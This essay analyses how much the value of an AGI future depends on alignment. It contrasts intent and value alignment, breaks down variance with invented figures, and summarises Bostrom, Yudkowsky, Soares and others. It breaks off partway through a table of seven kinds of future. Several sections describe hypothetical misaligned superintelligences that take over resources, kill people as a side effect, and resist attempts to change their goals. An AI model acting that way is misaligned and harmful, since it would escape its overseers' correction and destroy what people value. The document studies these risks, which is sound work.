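# How much of the value of a future with AGI depends on alignment

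## What is being claimed, and what does "alignment" mean in it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all the cognitive work that people do. Many researchers who study the risks from AI think that how good the long-term future will be depends mostly on whether AGI is aligned, meaning roughly that it tries to do what people want. They expect the future to be very good if AGI is aligned and worth little or nothing if it isn't. Because this is a claim about value, its truth depends partly on how AI will behave and partly on whose standard we use to judge the result.

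Three possible futures show how much the choice of standard matters. In the first, a human-directed future, people keep control of powerful AI and use the resources of the Solar System, and eventually other stars, as they like. In the second, a powerful AI with a badly chosen goal turns the same resources into paperclips. In the third, an AI arranges everything as a total utilitarian would wish. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best future has the largest sum of wellbeing, counted equally no matter who has it. The largest sum might come from an immense number of simulated minds, each as happy as its share of energy allows.

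To compare the three, score the best attainable future 1 and an empty universe 0, and let an evaluator (a person or a moral view) fill in the rest. "Best attainable" means the best that is physically and practically possible by that evaluator's own standard, so different evaluators put different futures at 1. Here is how someone with ordinary human values, who wants people to lead long, free and interesting lives, might score them beside a total utilitarian:

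| Future | Ordinary human values | Total utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Human-directed | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 |
| Optimised for total wellbeing | 0.2 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but if they are right, getting a human-directed future instead of paperclips is worth 0.9 to the person with ordinary values and 0.01 to the utilitarian. The utilitarian still prefers people to paperclips, but nearly everything she cares about depends on whether anyone uses the resources for wellbeing on the largest possible scale. Much of the dispute over alignment is about whether her 0.01 should be 0.5.

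*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to improve the long-term future, names points on such a scale. A near-best future has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. With the scores above, the human-directed future is near-best for one evaluator and far short of mostly-great for the other.

Assigning zero value to paperclips is also an assumption, at least when paperclips stand in for misaligned AI in general. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* points out that on standard total utilitarianism, an entity matters if it is conscious (the hedonistic version) or has preferences (the preference version), and whether it shares human preferences makes little intrinsic difference. The essay concludes that for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment work is very uncertain and plausibly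 close to neutral. This conclusion rests more on ignorance than on a finding that aligned and unaligned futures are equally good. The essay finds considerations on both sides of whether unaligned AIs would be less likely to be conscious, or to bring about consciousness, and reaches no clear answer.

### Why the long-term future could hold so much value

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the standard case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). With very advanced technology, he argued, the reachable part of the universe could sustain a very large population of people living happy lives. Each year before civilisation develops that technology and settles space is a year in which those lives go unlived, so on plausible assumptions delay loses an enormous amount of value. Even so, Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians should care above all about safety, rather than speed. By safety he meant the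 probability that civilisation settles space at all.

Suppose the reachable resources could support flourishing lives for a billion years, each year as good as the next. Delaying the start by one year would lose a billionth of the total value, while lowering the probability of ever starting by one percentage point would lose a hundredth of it in expectation, as much as a delay of ten million years. Some writers have since used Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss that extinction would bring. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* suggests "astronomical stakes" for that idea, which would leave "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay.

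For AI, the relevant measure of safety is the probability of a settlement that contains what the evaluator values. The probability of settlement alone is inadequate, because an AI that turned other stars into paperclips would settle space as thoroughly as people would. The argument also addresses how large a future scored 1 would be, but not how close to 1 a human-directed future would come.

The argument also assumes scope-sensitive values, on which twice the resources, used well, are worth about twice as much. Total utilitarianism is the clearest example. Many people's values are largely scope-insensitive, so a small share of the universe would satisfy most of what they want. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) suggests that if the benefits of advanced AI are vast enough, even a tiny share guarantees a person a very long and very good life, so the exact division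 matters less than making sure that everybody gets something. That is sound advice for people who want good lives for themselves and those they love, but a total utilitarian can't accept it so easily, because for her nearly all the value is in the remaining 99.99%.

However, misalignment is no less serious for a person with scope-insensitive values, because someone who would be content with one planet still loses everything if she gets none.

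### Two senses of alignment

In the same essay, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most capable people at almost everything, including original science, good judgement and dealing with others. He argues that the first one might have no rival, because it would do research better than people and quickly develop any technology they can now foresee, including advanced weapons. It might then be able to stop anyone from interfering with its top goal. He adds that this goal would tend to last, because an agent whose top goal is X has a reason not to turn itself into one that wants Y, which would make X less likely. This argument requires a clearly identified top goal. Bostrom grants that people may not have one, and he applies the argument only to a superintelligence built to have one.

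If an AI is this powerful and its aims are this fixed, a great deal depends on what those aims are. Bostrom's example of how they could go wrong is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible and that would resist any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team could build one by making a big mistake in designing its goal system, and it would convert first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The paperclips stand for anything the evaluator finds worthless.

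Writers use "alignment" differently depending on what they count as getting an AI's aims right. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the narrower meaning in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), where he said that an AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. This definition concerns the AI's motive, so an intent-aligned AI can still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. The definition also doesn't require that the people giving the instructions want anything good, so an AI that sincerely helps a tyrant is intent-aligned with the tyrant.

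The broader meaning of "alignment" makes goodness part of the definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of the early theory in this area, uses the term in *AI alignment* for the whole research topic of developing advanced AI such that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". He treats "good" as a placeholder for complicated ideas still under debate. His definition covers results as well as motives, while value alignment, as used here, covers only the AI's aims. A value-aligned AI pursues what is good, or what people would want after ideal reflection.

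That last phrase needs explaining, and the best-known explanation is in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A has given him what he asked for without helping him. Fred's decision was for box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition was for box B.

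Correcting a mistaken guess is an easy case. Yudkowsky's harder example is Fred, who wants to kill Steve and sincerely says that Steve must be stopped from hurting others. Suppose Fred's real motive is hatred, he believes hatred never justifies killing, and he would look back on the plan with horror if he hated less. In that case, Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Fred may be unable to see this today, but he could come to see it with time and argument. Yudkowsky wants an AI to be much more hesitant about acting on more distant conclusions, which the present Fred would find incomprehensible.

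"Coherent extrapolated volition" extends the idea to humanity. It is what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. An AI built to follow it would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement isn't decided by majority vote. If the wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and fail visibly rather than guess. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an example of how partial the agreement could be. After reflection, nearly all people might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about other things.

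One can use the idea of reflected values without the rest of this proposal. A person's reflected values are what she would value after learning more and thinking longer, under conditions she would endorse. An evaluator can score a future by her present values or her reflected ones, and the two scores may differ.

Fred's boxes also show that intent alignment is more than literal obedience. An AI that tries to do what Fred wants would tell him about box B. But it would have no mandate to work out what Fred would think about ethics after a century of study and act on that despite his protests, which is the kind of help that distinguishes value alignment from intent alignment.

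### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that the future depends on alignment may mean any of three things.

- **The variance claim:** whether AI is aligned accounts for most of the uncertainty about how good the future will be. The share of variance is the fraction of that uncertainty that would disappear, on average, on learning the answer.
- **The loss claim:** a future with misaligned AI has, in expectation, much less than half the value of a future with aligned AI.
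- **The priority claim:** alignment is the best thing to work on.

The loss claim can be true while the variance claim is false. Suppose every future with misaligned AI is worth 0, 99 in 100 futures with aligned AI are worth 0.001, and the remaining one is worth 1. Misalignment would then lose all the value, but someone who learned that AI will be aligned would still know almost nothing about how good the future will be, because nearly all the uncertainty is about whether it will be the one worth 1. The variance claim can also be true while the loss claim is false. If every aligned future were worth 0.9 and every misaligned one 0.6, alignment would explain all of the variance, but misalignment would lose only a third of the value.

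In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025), a philosopher at Forethought, describes the prevailing approach to improving the future as avoiding "roughly zero-value" outcomes, including human extinction and takeover by misaligned AI. Treating takeover as roughly zero-value is the strongest form of the loss claim. MacAskill then explores the alternative of improving the futures in which humanity survives, which would be pointless if survival with aligned AI already guaranteed nearly all the possible value.

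The priority claim depends on how much a person's work can change and what else she could do, as well as on the stakes and the probability of failure. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano puts the chance of misalignment in his narrow sense at about 10%, lower than many people concerned about AI do. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because a thousandth of a 5% change is one in 20,000, which he calls a good deal. In 2003 Bostrom considered the stakes very high, but he recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could help against other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

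### Early statements

The loss claim has clear precedents. Bostrom wrote about the choice of a superintelligence's top goal that "Our entire future may hinge on how we solve these problems." He was concerned with more than whether the AI obeys its makers. He also lists the risks that the makers might build it to serve only themselves, and that it might bring about a false utopia, which seems attractive at first but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

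A year later Yudkowsky wrote that without a technical solution, the intentions of a superintelligence's would-be designer "will be irrelevant to the outcome". He did not think that technical success would be enough, though. A project that solved every other problem would still need "a nice task" for the AI, and he compared a project without one to a revolution that wins power and then wreaks havoc, as he thought most successful revolutions do.

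Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky mentions variance in these passages. The variance claim is a more exact version of their idea, and we shouldn't assume that either would endorse it for intent alignment.

*We're all in this together*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes much nearer to it. According to the post, the only thing that matters now is which of two engineering problems is solved first, and the head of OpenAI won't get "a shinier utopia" than anyone else if alignment comes in time. That could hold if an aligned AI serves everyone alike. A reader objected in a reply that an aligned AGI does what its designers intended, and that the utopias of most people, companies and governments in history would be death or a hellscape for most others. The post and the reply use "alignment" in different senses, and the strong conclusion is plausible only in the post's sense.

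### When the claim is true by definition

Suppose an AI has the power to decide the future and is value-aligned by the evaluator's own standard. The future will then score close to 1, because a score of 1 requires little more than an AI that pursues the good and has the power to achieve it. To say that the value of the future depends on alignment in this sense is to say little more than that good futures are good, since anything that goes wrong counts as a failure of alignment. For example, if people keep control of AI and waste the resources of space on status contests, this definition implies that the AI wasn't value-aligned.

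The variance claim is still not quite a tautology on this reading, because an AI could pursue the good and fail, through error or conflict with rivals. Futures without value alignment may also differ a lot in value. If some are filled with paperclips and worth 0, while others are muddled but decent civilisations worth 0.6, then learning that AI won't be value-aligned still leaves much uncertainty about how good the future will be. But these are minor qualifications, and the people who dispute the claim are mostly disputing something else.

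If "alignment" means intent alignment, the claim can be false. It holds only if the people who direct AI want outcomes that the evaluator would rate highly and succeed in bringing them about, and if misaligned AI would produce little value by comparison. Neither condition is true by definition. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* accepts that humanity will almost certainly go extinct if nobody can align AI with its creators' intentions. But it argues that aligning AI with its creators' desires, and not with those of humanity as a whole, would still end badly for most people, and notes that for-profit corporations do much of the leading work on powerful models. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that solving intent alignment before anyone has aligned AI with democratically determined values would leave the risk of catastrophe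 too high, and might increase it.

Both essays argue from incentives and institutions, and there is no data yet to test their arguments against, so how likely such outcomes are remains open. But they describe coherent futures in which AI does exactly what the people directing it want and the result is poor. The total utilitarian's 0.01 in the table above is another such case, and it doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions, only that people use the universe's resources for what people usually want. From here on, "aligned" without a qualifier means intent-aligned.

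## How can one calculate the share of value that depends on alignment?

Testing the variance claim requires a measure of how uncertain someone is about the value of the future, and the usual measure is variance. To calculate it, one lists the possible futures, scores the value of each, and averages the scores, weighting each by that future's probability. This average is the mean, or expected value. The variance is the average squared distance between the scores and the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly a typical distance. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0, the mean is 0.45, both outcomes are 0.45 away from it, and the variance is 0.45 squared, or about 0.20.

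Variance is convenient here because, by the law of total variance, it divides exactly into two parts when futures are grouped by whether AI is aligned. The first part comes from the gap between the two groups' average scores. The second comes from differences within each group, such as the difference between a wise human-directed future and a wasteful one. Learning whether AI is aligned would, on average, remove the first part and leave the second.

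Write p for the probability that AI is aligned. Let m₁ and v₁ be the mean and variance of value among aligned futures, and m₀ and v₀ the mean and variance among misaligned ones. Then:

- Variance between the groups: B = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)²
- Average variance within the groups: W = p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₀
- Share of variance due to alignment: B / (B + W)

The overall mean lies between the two group means, (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) from the aligned mean and p(m₁ − m₀) from the misaligned one. The sum of the squares of these distances, weighted by p and 1 − p respectively, simplifies to the expression for B.

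For a given gap between the means, B is largest when p is 0.5. It falls to zero when p is 0 or 1, because someone who is already certain about alignment has nothing to learn about it. Alignment accounts for more than half of the variance when B is larger than W. At p = 0.5, the gap between the means must be more than twice the typical spread within the groups (the square root of W). At p = 0.9 it must be more than 3.3 times the spread, and at p = 0.99 more than about ten times.

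### Three invented cases

Nobody has measured these inputs, and the numbers below are illustrations rather than estimates.

The first example is a person with ordinary human values who thinks alignment has a 50% chance. She expects aligned futures to average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and misaligned futures to average 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap between the means is 0.78, so B is 0.25 × 0.78², or 0.152. W is the average of 0.15² and 0.05², or 0.0125. Alignment therefore accounts for about 92% of her uncertainty.

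Suppose she becomes 99% confident that AI will be aligned and changes nothing else. B drops to 0.006 and W rises to 0.022, so the share falls to about 21%. She still thinks misalignment would destroy nearly everything she values, but she no longer expects it. Most of her remaining uncertainty is about how good the aligned future will be. If she gave misalignment the 10% chance that Christiano does, the share would be 73%.

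Heritability in genetics is a close parallel. It is the proportion of a trait's variance in a population that is due to genetic variance (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Heritability*). Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974) pointed out in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that this proportion depends on the mix of genotypes and environments in the population studied. A gene can be vital to a trait and still explain little of its variance if nearly everyone carries it. The same is true of alignment at p = 0.99, since nearly all the possible futures are aligned.

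The third case is a total utilitarian who again gives alignment a 50% chance. She values a future at 1 if somebody uses the available resources for wellbeing on the largest scale, and at 0.001 otherwise. She gives the higher-value outcome a 5% chance if AI is aligned and a 1% chance if it is misaligned. The mean values are then 0.051 and 0.011. B is 0.0004 and W is 0.0286, so alignment accounts for about 1.4% of the variance.

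Her assumption that the best outcome is more likely with aligned AI has some support, but only from informal argument. A commenter in the forum discussion *What's the argument for why an AI future will create lots of value* predicts that most of the expected value, by the standard of hedonistic total utilitarianism, will come from people at least partly sympathetic to that view or similar ones, and guesses that humans are more likely than AI systems to hold such values. This would support giving aligned AI the higher probability, 5% rather than 1%, but it isn't a basis for the size of either number.

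### Variance, expected loss and the gain from acting

For the utilitarian, alignment more than quadruples the expected value of the future, from 0.011 to 0.051. She would lose 78% of the expected value if AI turned out misaligned. The loss claim is therefore true even though the variance claim is false, so a small share of variance doesn't mean the stakes are small.

The share is small because the best outcome is improbable whether or not AI is aligned. Before learning anything about alignment, she gives it a 3% chance. Learning the answer would move this to 5% or 1%, a large proportional change that on average leaves her almost as unsure as before. Learning that AI will be aligned would make her more uncertain. The total variance in her case is 0.029, but among aligned futures alone it is 0.047, because the best outcome is more likely there. Lewontin describes the same effect in genetics,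 where fixing one source of variation can increase the total. The share of variance is an average over both possible answers, so it doesn't imply that aligning AI would make the future more predictable.

Alignment's share is still small under a measure of uncertainty that, unlike variance, doesn't square distances. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) proposes comparing the whole probability distribution before and after learning an input, because variance only partly describes uncertainty. One way to do that for the utilitarian is to measure her uncertainty in bits of information. Learning whether AI is aligned would then remove about 6% of it, roughly four times the 1.4% share of variance.

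For someone deciding what to do, expected value is more useful than variance. The expected value of the future is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. Compared with certain alignment, the possibility of misalignment therefore costs (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), and raising p by one percentage point gains a hundredth of m₁ − m₀. The three cases look quite different by these measures:

| | Ordinary values, p = 0.5 | Ordinary values, p = 0.99 | Utilitarian, p = 0.5 |
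|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 92% | 21% | 1.4% |
| Expected loss from possible misalignment | 0.39 | 0.0078 | 0.020 |
| Gain from one more percentage point of p | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0004 |

For the person with ordinary values, raising the probability of alignment by one percentage point is worth the same at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99, although the share of variance drops from 92% to 21%. The number of points left to gain changes, and so, probably, does the difficulty of gaining each one. Lewontin objected to a similar mistake about heritability, which people treated as a sign of how well an intervention would work. He wrote that a simple change of environment can completely alter a trait even if its heritability is 1.

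The utilitarian gains less from each percentage point of p, and she may have better options than raising it. If she could raise the chance of the best outcome in aligned futures from 5% to 6%, expected value would rise by 0.005, about twelve times as much as from raising p by one percentage point. But one of these changes may take far more effort than the other, so this comparison alone doesn't settle what she should work on.

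Engineers face a similar choice of measure when they decide which uncertainties to study. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) recommends information value, which is how much learning a given fact would improve a person's decisions, in expectation. In its worked example, a buyer chooses among three protection systems that cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros. Once expected damage is added, the 15-million system is cheapest, at 15.84 million. If the buyer chooses that system, the strength of the 13-million one has no effect on damage, so it explains none of the variance in damage. Yet learning that strength is worth 459,000 euros, more than learning anything else that further study could settle, because the buyer would switch to the 13-million system if it turned out to be strong enough.

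Straub and colleagues also find that a fact's share of variance equals its share of the total information value when a person's only decision is to state an estimate and her penalty is the square of her error. The share of variance is therefore a good measure for a forecaster who wants to predict how good the future will be. Someone choosing a career instead needs facts that could change her choice, such as how much a year of her work would change p. Learning whether AI will eventually be aligned is worth nothing to her if she would do the same work either way.

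### When alignment and good direction multiply

So far, m₁ and v₁ have stood for everything that people might do with aligned AI. A slightly richer model separates two conditions for a good future. Let A be 1 if AI is aligned and 0 if it isn't, and let H be the quality of human direction, meaning the score the future would get if people were in control of aligned AI. The value of the future is A × H. It is 0 whenever AI is misaligned, however wisely people would have acted. (MacAskill uses a similar product, of surviving and flourishing.)

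Suppose that H has mean m and variance s², and that A and H are independent. The total variance then has three pieces:

- p(1 − p)m² from alignment alone
- p²s² from the quality of direction alone
- p(1 − p)s² from the two together

The last piece is an interaction, because each factor changes how much the other matters. The quality of direction makes no difference if AI is misaligned, and neither does alignment if people would waste the universe anyway.

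People can credit the interaction to different factors, and *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, 2018) describes and compares the main options. The first-order Sobol index of alignment is the fraction of the total variance that comes from alignment alone. The total Sobol index adds every interaction that involves alignment. If the factors are independent, the first-order index is the average fraction of the variance that someone removes by learning about alignment before anything else, and the total index is the average fraction she removes by learning about it after everything else.

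The first-order and total indices can give very different answers. Suppose that AI is aligned with probability one half and that, independently, people would either use it perfectly (H = 1) or waste it completely (H = 0), each with probability one half. The future is worth 1 if AI is aligned and people use it perfectly, and 0 otherwise. The variance is then 3/16, made up of 1/16 from alignment alone, 1/16 from the quality of direction alone, and 1/16 from their interaction. Alignment accounts for a third of the variance under the first-order index and two thirds under the total index, even though the probabilities and scores are the same. The quality of direction also accounts for two thirds under the total index. These two shares add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction.

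A third method, the Shapley effect, divides the interaction equally and would give each coin one half. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque describe a more extreme example, in which the output is the product of two independent, normally distributed inputs that both average zero. Each input has a first-order index of 0, a total index of 100% and a Shapley effect of 50%. Knowing one input alone doesn't help predict whether the product will be above or below zero. Similarly, suppose an evaluator thought that human-directed futures were as likely to be terrible as wonderful, so that m was 0. The first-order index of alignment would then be 0, even though alignment would determine whether people could bring about either kind of future.

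The share of variance as defined here is the first-order index. It is the natural choice for the variance claim because it measures how much someone would learn about the future's value, given what she knows today, by finding out how alignment turns out. But someone who says that the future "depends on" alignment may mean the total index, and should say so if so.

Neither index measures how necessary a factor is. *A perspective on interaction effects in genetic association studies* gives an example in which a gene and an exposure have an effect only in combination. If 30% of people carry the gene and 70% have the exposure, the gene alone explains 2.56% of the variance in the outcome and the exposure alone explains 0.47%. The rarer condition explains more of the variance, although both are necessary. Likewise, if alignment has a 90% chance and perfect direction a 10% chance, about 1% of the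 variance comes from alignment alone, 89% from direction alone and 10% from the two together, even though the future has no value without both. Lewontin compares this sort of problem to two men building a wall, one mixing the mortar and the other laying the bricks. He says it would be absurd to measure their contributions by the volumes of mortar and bricks.

### When alignment and good direction go together

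The product model assumes that alignment and the quality of direction are independent, but they may well not be. A society careful enough to align its AI might also be careful in using it. The basic formula still works in that case, because m₁ is the average value of the futures in which AI is aligned. However, the gap between m₁ and m₀ then comes partly from the effect of alignment and partly from the fact that more careful societies are more likely to achieve it.

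Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque show how misleading this can be. In one of their models, the output is the sum of three inputs. The first varies little, but it has a correlation of 0.75 with each of the others. It explains 95% of the output's variance if we include what we can infer from it about the other two, but less than 0.1% if we don't. Cutting its standard deviation by a fifth lowers the output's variance from 2.06 to 1.95, while the same cut to the third input lowers it to 1.60.

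Something similar could be true of alignment. If a researcher finds a technical method that would let even a careless society align its AI, the futures she adds to the aligned group may be worse than those already in it. The gain from her work would then be smaller than m₁ − m₀. The formula gives the value of *learning* that AI is aligned, which is also the value of *making* it aligned only if the added futures resemble those already in the group.

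### The inputs that decide the answer

A precise-looking share such as 92% is no more reliable than the guesses that go into it. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) notes that these indices can be sensitive to the assumed distributions of the inputs, although the inputs' relative importance is sometimes more stable. When the guesses are this rough, knowing which of them affect the result is more useful than the share itself.

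The probability of alignment, p, greatly affects the share only when it is close to 0 or 1. For the person with ordinary values, the share stays above 70% for any p from about 0.1 to 0.9. So people who disagree about whether p is 0.4 or 0.7 have little reason to disagree about the variance claim.

For the utilitarian, the most important input is how often human-directed futures come close to the best attainable. If she raises the chance of the best outcome with aligned AI from 5% to 80% and keeps the other numbers, alignment's share rises from 1.4% to 65%. She might do this if she came to think that people would reflect and converge on something like her values. The spread v₁ also matters to both evaluators. It is large if the outcome depends heavily on which people direct the AI, or on whether they reflect and trade before they use the resources.

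The remaining inputs, m₀ and v₀, describe futures run by misaligned AI. The person with ordinary values assumed that nearly all of these futures are worthless. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* gives a reason to doubt that they are so uniform. It notes that most people like happiness, love, games and friendship, so human values may vary fairly little, whereas there is "truly massive uncertainty" about what future AI systems will value. A wide spread is hard to combine with a mean of 0.02 unless some futures score below 0, the score of an empty universe, because scores that are never negative can average 0.02 only if nearly all of them are tiny. Someone persuaded by the essay would probably raise both m₀ and v₀. If misaligned futures average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and alignment has even odds, the share for ordinary values falls from 92% to 62%. If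 some misaligned futures are much worse than an empty universe, v₀ grows further while m₀ falls, and the share could rise or fall.

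## Why might alignment decide almost everything?

Alignment accounts for nearly all the uncertainty about the future if nearly all misaligned futures are nearly worthless and nearly all aligned ones are close to the best attainable. A graph of the probability of each score would then have one tall peak near 0 and another near 1. *Why I do not have bimodal prediction on future value* rejects this two-peaked picture, saying that it comes from years of argument about AI risk and that no particular thinker necessarily holds it. But there are serious arguments for each peak, mostly from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

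### Why an AI's aims would settle so much

Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might have no rival. If so, its aims would determine what happens to everything within its reach. This could go badly even if it isn't hostile. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking, shortly before the book came out, that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people at all, people tend to die as a side effect. *Losing the Future*, part of the book's online supplement, says the damage could extend to a few billion galaxies at most, because the speed of light and the expansion of the universe prevent anything done on Earth from affecting the rest.

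An AI whose aim is unrelated to good lives is also unlikely to produce them by accident. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that flourishing people aren't the most efficient solution to the overwhelming majority of problems. Feeding, housing and entertaining a person takes energy that a paperclip-making AI could use to make more paperclips. Flourishing people will therefore exist in the long run only if that is one of the AI's aims.

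Bostrom argues that a top goal tends to last, which is a reason to doubt that a very intelligent AI would notice that its goal was pointless and change it.

A more plausible objection is that some of what we value is useful to any capable mind. An agent that gets stuck repeating itself will fail at science and engineering, so perhaps every superintelligence would end up with something like boredom. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* lists a version of this idea among the arguments for rushing ahead that Yudkowsky and Soares reject. Yudkowsky argues that exploration is useful only up to a point. An AI looking for the best paperclip design will test new ones for as long as the expected improvement justifies the resources it uses, and then make the best design it has found over and over. People want novelty for its own sake, which he attributes to an accident of evolution. The objection is therefore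 a reason to expect some varied and ingenious work from a misaligned AI, but not to expect that work to fill much of the time or space available.

### Why a small omission might lose nearly everything

So far this is an argument about an AI with entirely foreign aims. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) goes further and argues that an AI could have most of our values and still produce a future with "almost nothing of worth". He imagines three minds:

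- One has nearly all of human values except boredom, and replays a single highly optimised experience until the end of time.
- Another pursues the feelings people most enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and has done neither.
- The last has every human value except the value of subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but there is nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite know whether this one is possible.

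He claims that more than one omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most likely candidates, and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value. He adds that we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few things. This is in slight tension with the 2009 essay, where he requires "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morality. If a few broad traits are enough for friendship, some futures that depart from human values in many details could still be worth a good deal.

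*Complexity of value* defines complexity as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even their shortest full description would be long. Fragility is the separate thesis that losing a small part of that description could give results most of us would find unacceptable, just as getting nine of the ten digits of a phone number right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. If both are true, an AI's makers are likely to leave something out, and even a small omission could make the outcome unacceptable.

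How much value is lost when an AI's goals omit something depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a future's value depends on how pleasant and how varied its experiences are, and an AI that cares only about pleasantness devotes all of its fixed resources to that and none to variety. If value is the product of the amounts devoted to each, this future is worth 0. If value is instead the sum of their square roots, so that each additional unit adds less, the same future is worth 71% of the best one. The phone number example is like the product. Yudkowsky uses his examples to argue that human values are too, at least in a few respects.

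The toy case also shows why the argument is about powerful AI in particular. A person who cares too little about variety will usually leave some of it in place, because removing it takes effort. Effort doesn't hold back a strong optimiser, which will give up anything outside its objective for even a slight gain on that objective.

The evidence for this argument is our reaction to thought experiments. Most people would probably regard one experience repeated forever as a nearly total loss, so the argument is strong for them. It is much weaker for a hedonistic utilitarian, who might score the first of the three futures close to 1. People also differ from one another in what they value, so the argument may count against many human-directed futures too, and MacAskill applies a version of it to them.

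In more recent writing, Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI that lacks only a taste for novelty, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost surely stop the AI before it acted. They use the example to distinguish two meanings of "partly aligned". An AI might have all human values but give them little weight, and spend a billionth of the universe on them once its other wants were met. Or it might have only fragments of human values, distorted by its other drives. They think fragments are far more likely, and that people are wrong to expect a modest but pleasant future from them. For example, an AI that cared slightly about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die.

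They also deny that fragility makes the problem hopeless. In principle, an AI could have the goal of doing what people mean, or what they would want if they were wiser, so nobody would have to list and weigh every human desire. But they doubt that anyone could instil such a goal with current methods, which grow an AI through training rather than designing it piece by piece.

### Why there might be nobody to enjoy it

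A strange future could still be full of beings whose lives go well by their own standards. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome such beings alongside humanity or its descendants. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that they care about minds with nothing human about them, but that they expect a misaligned superintelligence to be a disaster even by that broad standard. They argue that most possible minds have no interest in the flourishing of other kinds of mind. If one of these minds gained control, it would have every reason to use up the resources that a varied civilisation would need.

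They illustrate this with a parable Soares wrote in 2023. An AI takes galaxy after galaxy and fills them with puppet shows that satisfy abstract drives it picked up in training. The shows are endlessly complex, and no two puppets speak alike. But there is no audience, because minds with feelings weren't an efficient way to put on more shows, and the AI itself never had feelings.

The parable assumes that an AI can be enormously capable without being conscious. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that artificial intelligence probably doesn't require artificial consciousness. Soares had argued for this at more length in a 2022 essay written with Rob Bensinger, where he describes a time machine that carries out random actions, checks whether a chosen outcome has occurred, and resets time if it hasn't. If the chosen outcome were a universe full of paperclips,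 the machine would look from outside like a brilliant planner that foresees every obstacle, even though it only acts at random, checks the result and resets.

Soares grants that nobody could build this machine, so the example shows only that steering the future and having experiences are different things. It leaves open whether a physical system that has to model the world, and perhaps itself, would be conscious as a result. Soares thinks human consciousness is a fairly accidental product of our evolution. He gives odds of one to two or one to three that many advanced alien species are sentient rather than few, and a one in four chance that his thinking on the subject contains huge mistakes. Someone less confident than he is should expect misaligned futures to vary more in value, since conscious AIs could have lives worth living or lives of great suffering.

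### Why aligned futures might be nearly all good

The peak near 1 needs a separate argument, because people could use an aligned AI selfishly. In a comment on the 2022 essay, Bensinger replied that the universe holds so much that his own selfish desires would be satisfied almost immediately, leaving the rest for the welfare of other minds.

The quantities support his argument. A few billion galaxies shared among about eight billion people is roughly one galaxy for every two or three people. If everyone took a whole star for private use, that would be less than a millionth of the stars. Even a thoroughly selfish population would have almost all of these resources left over once it had all the comfort, safety and company it could use.

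However, some selfish wants have no such limit. A person who wants to be richer than her neighbour can always use another galaxy if her neighbour is also acquiring more. Abundance also lets people be generous with little sacrifice, but it doesn't ensure that they want something the evaluator values. They might use the remaining resources to support flourishing lives or to build monuments to a religion. They might also leave those resources unused, which would be a nearly total waste for an evaluator with scope-sensitive values.

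Soares thinks that people left to themselves would probably do fine, and that it would take somebody else to destroy them. His optimism depends on people being able to leave a failing society and try another way of living. Otherwise, he sees a large chance that humanity gets stuck in a bad arrangement. He was discussing a humanity without superintelligence, but an aligned AI that enforced one government's wishes everywhere could also stop people from leaving.

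### Seven kinds of future

In their 2022 essay, Soares and Bensinger spell out what this implies by sorting futures into seven bins. I describe the bins below and give each a value I invented, on the scale where the best attainable future scores 1.

| Bin | What it covers | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 1 |
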